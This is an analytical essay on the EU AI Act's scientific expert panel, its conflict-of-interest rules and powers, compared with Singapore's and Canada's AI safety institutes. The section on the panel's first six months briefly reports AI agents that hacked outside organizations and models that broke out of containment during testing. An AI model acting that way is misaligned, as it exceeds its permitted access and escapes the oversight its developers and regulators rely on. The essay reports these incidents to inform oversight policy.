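The European Commission announced the 60 members of its expert panel on June 1, 2026, almost a year after it opened the call. They include at least one national of every EU country. Forty-nine come from the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the minimum. The other eleven include the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, who also advised the UK's taskforce in 2023. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the quotas excluded stronger applicants, but the panel still includes several people who test frontier models for a living.

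Most members work at universities. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Three are at the University of Cambridge, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the members nominated as chair. Others, such as Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety in the US (CAIS, 2026), work for nonprofits.

### Ties to AI companies

During their terms, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's call, however, banned any contract with a provider. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the narrower ban is sensible. It also lets the Commission accept a contract that it considers harmless.

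Candidates had to declare their interests over the previous five years, including jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and support for research. The form covers financial and non-financial support to candidates and their research organizations, so it should reveal free computing credits, which published papers often omit. The Commission publishes the members' declarations.

Past ties do not disqualify anyone. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. The ban also applies to an expert's own contracts, which might not include agreements between the expert's employer and a vendor. For example, panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

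Campaigners at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked the Commission for a stricter approach. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) said the Commission could not manage academics' conflicts of interest and would have to eliminate them. It argued that AI companies had spent years building influence in universities. Citing a 2024 pharmaceuticals case, it also argued that companies could overturn the Commission's decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. It suggested moving experts with conflicts to a separate advisory forum, which represents industry and other interested groups.

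Zenner took the opposite view. He thought many of the best AI researchers had some contact with industry, through grants or paid testing, and that this was acceptable if enough panel members had no industry ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

The panel's size makes Zenner's approach easier to apply. Only three members normally work on each task, and the Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it chooses them. If one member has a tie to the company concerned, 59 others remain, whereas the FTC's only chief technologist had no substitute. The approach works less well when the whole panel votes, because the regulation has no explicit rule on whether a member with a tie must abstain.

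### From a warning to a decision

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one when members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk." Developers of models that meet those conditions have extra duties. The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

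An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can request documents, evaluate the model, require changes or close the alert. Like the American reactor safeguards committee, the panel can warn officials but cannot overrule them.

The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, can also ask for a company's confidential information if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request. The AI Office then judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can ask the company for the documents. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them, for a limited time. If the panel used such documents to prepare an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence.

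The Commission covers members' travel but pays them only when it appoints them as rapporteurs or contributors for a task that the AI Office has requested. Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, but the rules do not seem to provide pay for it. Members would therefore probably do the panel's most independent work unpaid, alongside their university jobs.

The Commission has legal powers to act on the panel's advice. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The UK and US testing bodies, by contrast, depend on vendors' consent. Panel members can also do more than advise, since the Commission can appoint them to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.

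### The panel's first six months

The panel's first urgent work followed a series of security incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. It was uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, a legal question that scientific advice can inform but not settle.

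On October 9 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed the incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to the two companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

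Within about six months of their appointment, the panel's outside experts had helped write questions for two of the world's leading AI companies, in an inquiry backed by the power to fine. This is the best evidence that the panel is useful, because a professor could not have done the same by publishing a paper on the incidents under inquiry.

Much of the panel's other work had barely started. Members met in person for the first time on November 23 and discussed their priorities on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert. The panel's first term ends in mid-2028, and its members will have spent about a quarter of it getting organized.

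The AI Office used its own powers to send its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Permanent officials were therefore doing this work before the panel began to help with it.

### The staff behind the panel

The panel's advice matters only if the AI Office has staff who can use it. In 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026, but it had no law to enforce.

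The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance do most of the enforcement work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts their combined staff at 71. The Commission hopes to add about 40 people in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), but this depends on its budget. If it fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, the member of parliament whom Zenner advises, has argued that they need at least 200.

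The call covers lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technical staff. New staff will start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Six years is longer than an American IPA assignment can last, but few people would leave a secure job for a contract that guarantees only one year.

Pay and nationality rules make recruitment harder for the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax for EU staff. These salaries are good by academic standards but far below what frontier AI vendors pay. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two people had left the office for the UK institute that year. The office can hire only EU citizens, but the panel can include some foreigners,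 so the office gets some help from people like Bengio, whom it could not employ.

Two senior posts at the EU's AI Office also stayed empty for at least a year. The safety unit had no head from the office's start in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse took over in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later. According to Euronews (2025), the job included leading the office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, especially their testing.

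The Commission eventually chose an academic, Alessandro Abate, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as a professor of verification and control, a field that uses mathematics to check how complex systems behave. His name was still on the panel's public list in November 2026, though the list may be out of date. If he holds both roles, he could vote for an alert as a panel member and then advise the office on how to respond. The panel's rules focus on independence from AI providers, but the AI Act also bars members from taking instructions from anyone, which would be difficult for someone who works for the office.

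### Singapore's institute at a university

Singapore designated an existing research center as its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) studies technology that helps people trust digital systems. Its $50 million grant, which began in October 2022 according to the center, comes from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government board that promotes and regulates the digital economy. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the new role to May 22, 2024. Because the university already had a team, the government did not have to recruit one or negotiate individual loans.

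The university hosts the center and presumably employs most of its researchers, while IMDA's officials work for the government. The Singapore AISI gives the center and IMDA joint responsibility for developing policies, technical work and foreign partnerships. The center's areas of interest are testing, safer model design, checking the origin of content, and governance. It aims to provide scientific input to the government's AI policy, not to make the policy.

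Companies have made their agreements with the government. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to work on ways to test frontier models, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) and Lee's *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). In October Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026) reports that the company promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. It is unclear whether researchers at NTU can test unreleased models or see confidential information under either agreement.

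IMDA has also kept the official role in testing. On the same day as the Anthropic agreement, it announced a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme for accrediting companies that test AI (AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026)). The center may have contributed research to the guide, but IMDA issued it under its own name and will run the scheme.

Hosting an institute at a university does not make it neutral. The center's stated goals include helping industry digitize and expanding Singapore's trust technology industry. The goal of helping industry digitize could make it reluctant to publish results that embarrass companies investing in Singapore. There is no public example of this. The UK and US bodies also belong to departments that promote technology.

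### Canada's research program

Canada separated research from government work more clearly. In November 2024 it announced the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Part of the money goes to CIFAR, a Toronto nonprofit that funds research teams across universities and countries. Academics propose projects to CIFAR, which chooses among them, and the researchers stay in their university jobs. The National Research Council of Canada, a government laboratory organization, handles projects that the government directs.

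CIFAR's program resembles the UK institute's research grants more than its testing teams. The program can pay for years of work on a problem that no ministry has thought to ask about. But a grant doesn't give a researcher the right to see a company's unreleased model, and the government doesn't have to act on the results. Officials who want an answer by a set date have to use the government's own stream.

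| | EU scientific panel | Singapore's center at NTU | Canada's CIFAR program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the experts | Mostly universities and nonprofits | Presumably NTU | Mostly universities |
| Who sets the work | Mainly the AI Office; members can start alerts | The center and IMDA | Researchers propose, CIFAR chooses |
| Tests companies' models | Only if the Commission appoints a member to do so | Studies testing; companies' agreements are with the government | Not part of its main role |
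| Can see confidential company information | Up to three members per task, if the AI Office agrees | Unclear | No special right |

### Weighing the two arrangements

A panel costs little because the experts' main employers pay their salaries, but it gets little of their time. If all 60 members of the EU's panel worked one day a month, they would do about as much work as three full-time employees. That is enough to improve a list of questions or criticize a test plan, but not to run tests on every new model. The panel can tell the AI Office that a company's evaluation was weak, but the office's own staff then have to design a better one.

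Unlike panel members who meet a few times a year, researchers in a hosted institute can work together for years, building software, repeating experiments and training new colleagues. A university can also hire doctoral students, whom IPA assignments largely exclude, and foreign researchers, most of whom the AI Office could not employ.

But this expertise belongs to the university. If Singapore ended the center's grant, or the center's best researchers left for a company, IMDA would keep only the tools and whatever its own officials had learned.

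The panel has more legal protection than Singapore's center seems to have, because the Commission cannot abolish it without a change to the AI Act. The national quotas that Zenner criticized also keep the panel at no fewer than about 30 members, as long as each country has a qualified applicant, whereas the American reactor safeguards committee has no minimum size. The Commission could still weaken the panel by requesting little work from it or closing its alerts.

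The EU's experts currently have a clearer route to influencing decisions than Singapore's. Their questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic through officials who could demand answers. Singapore's researchers may know as much about testing, but their findings affect decisions only if IMDA or the ministry chooses to use them. Singapore could reduce this difference by giving named researchers at NTU access to the models that companies share with the government. This would require the companies' consent and rules on what the researchers could publish.
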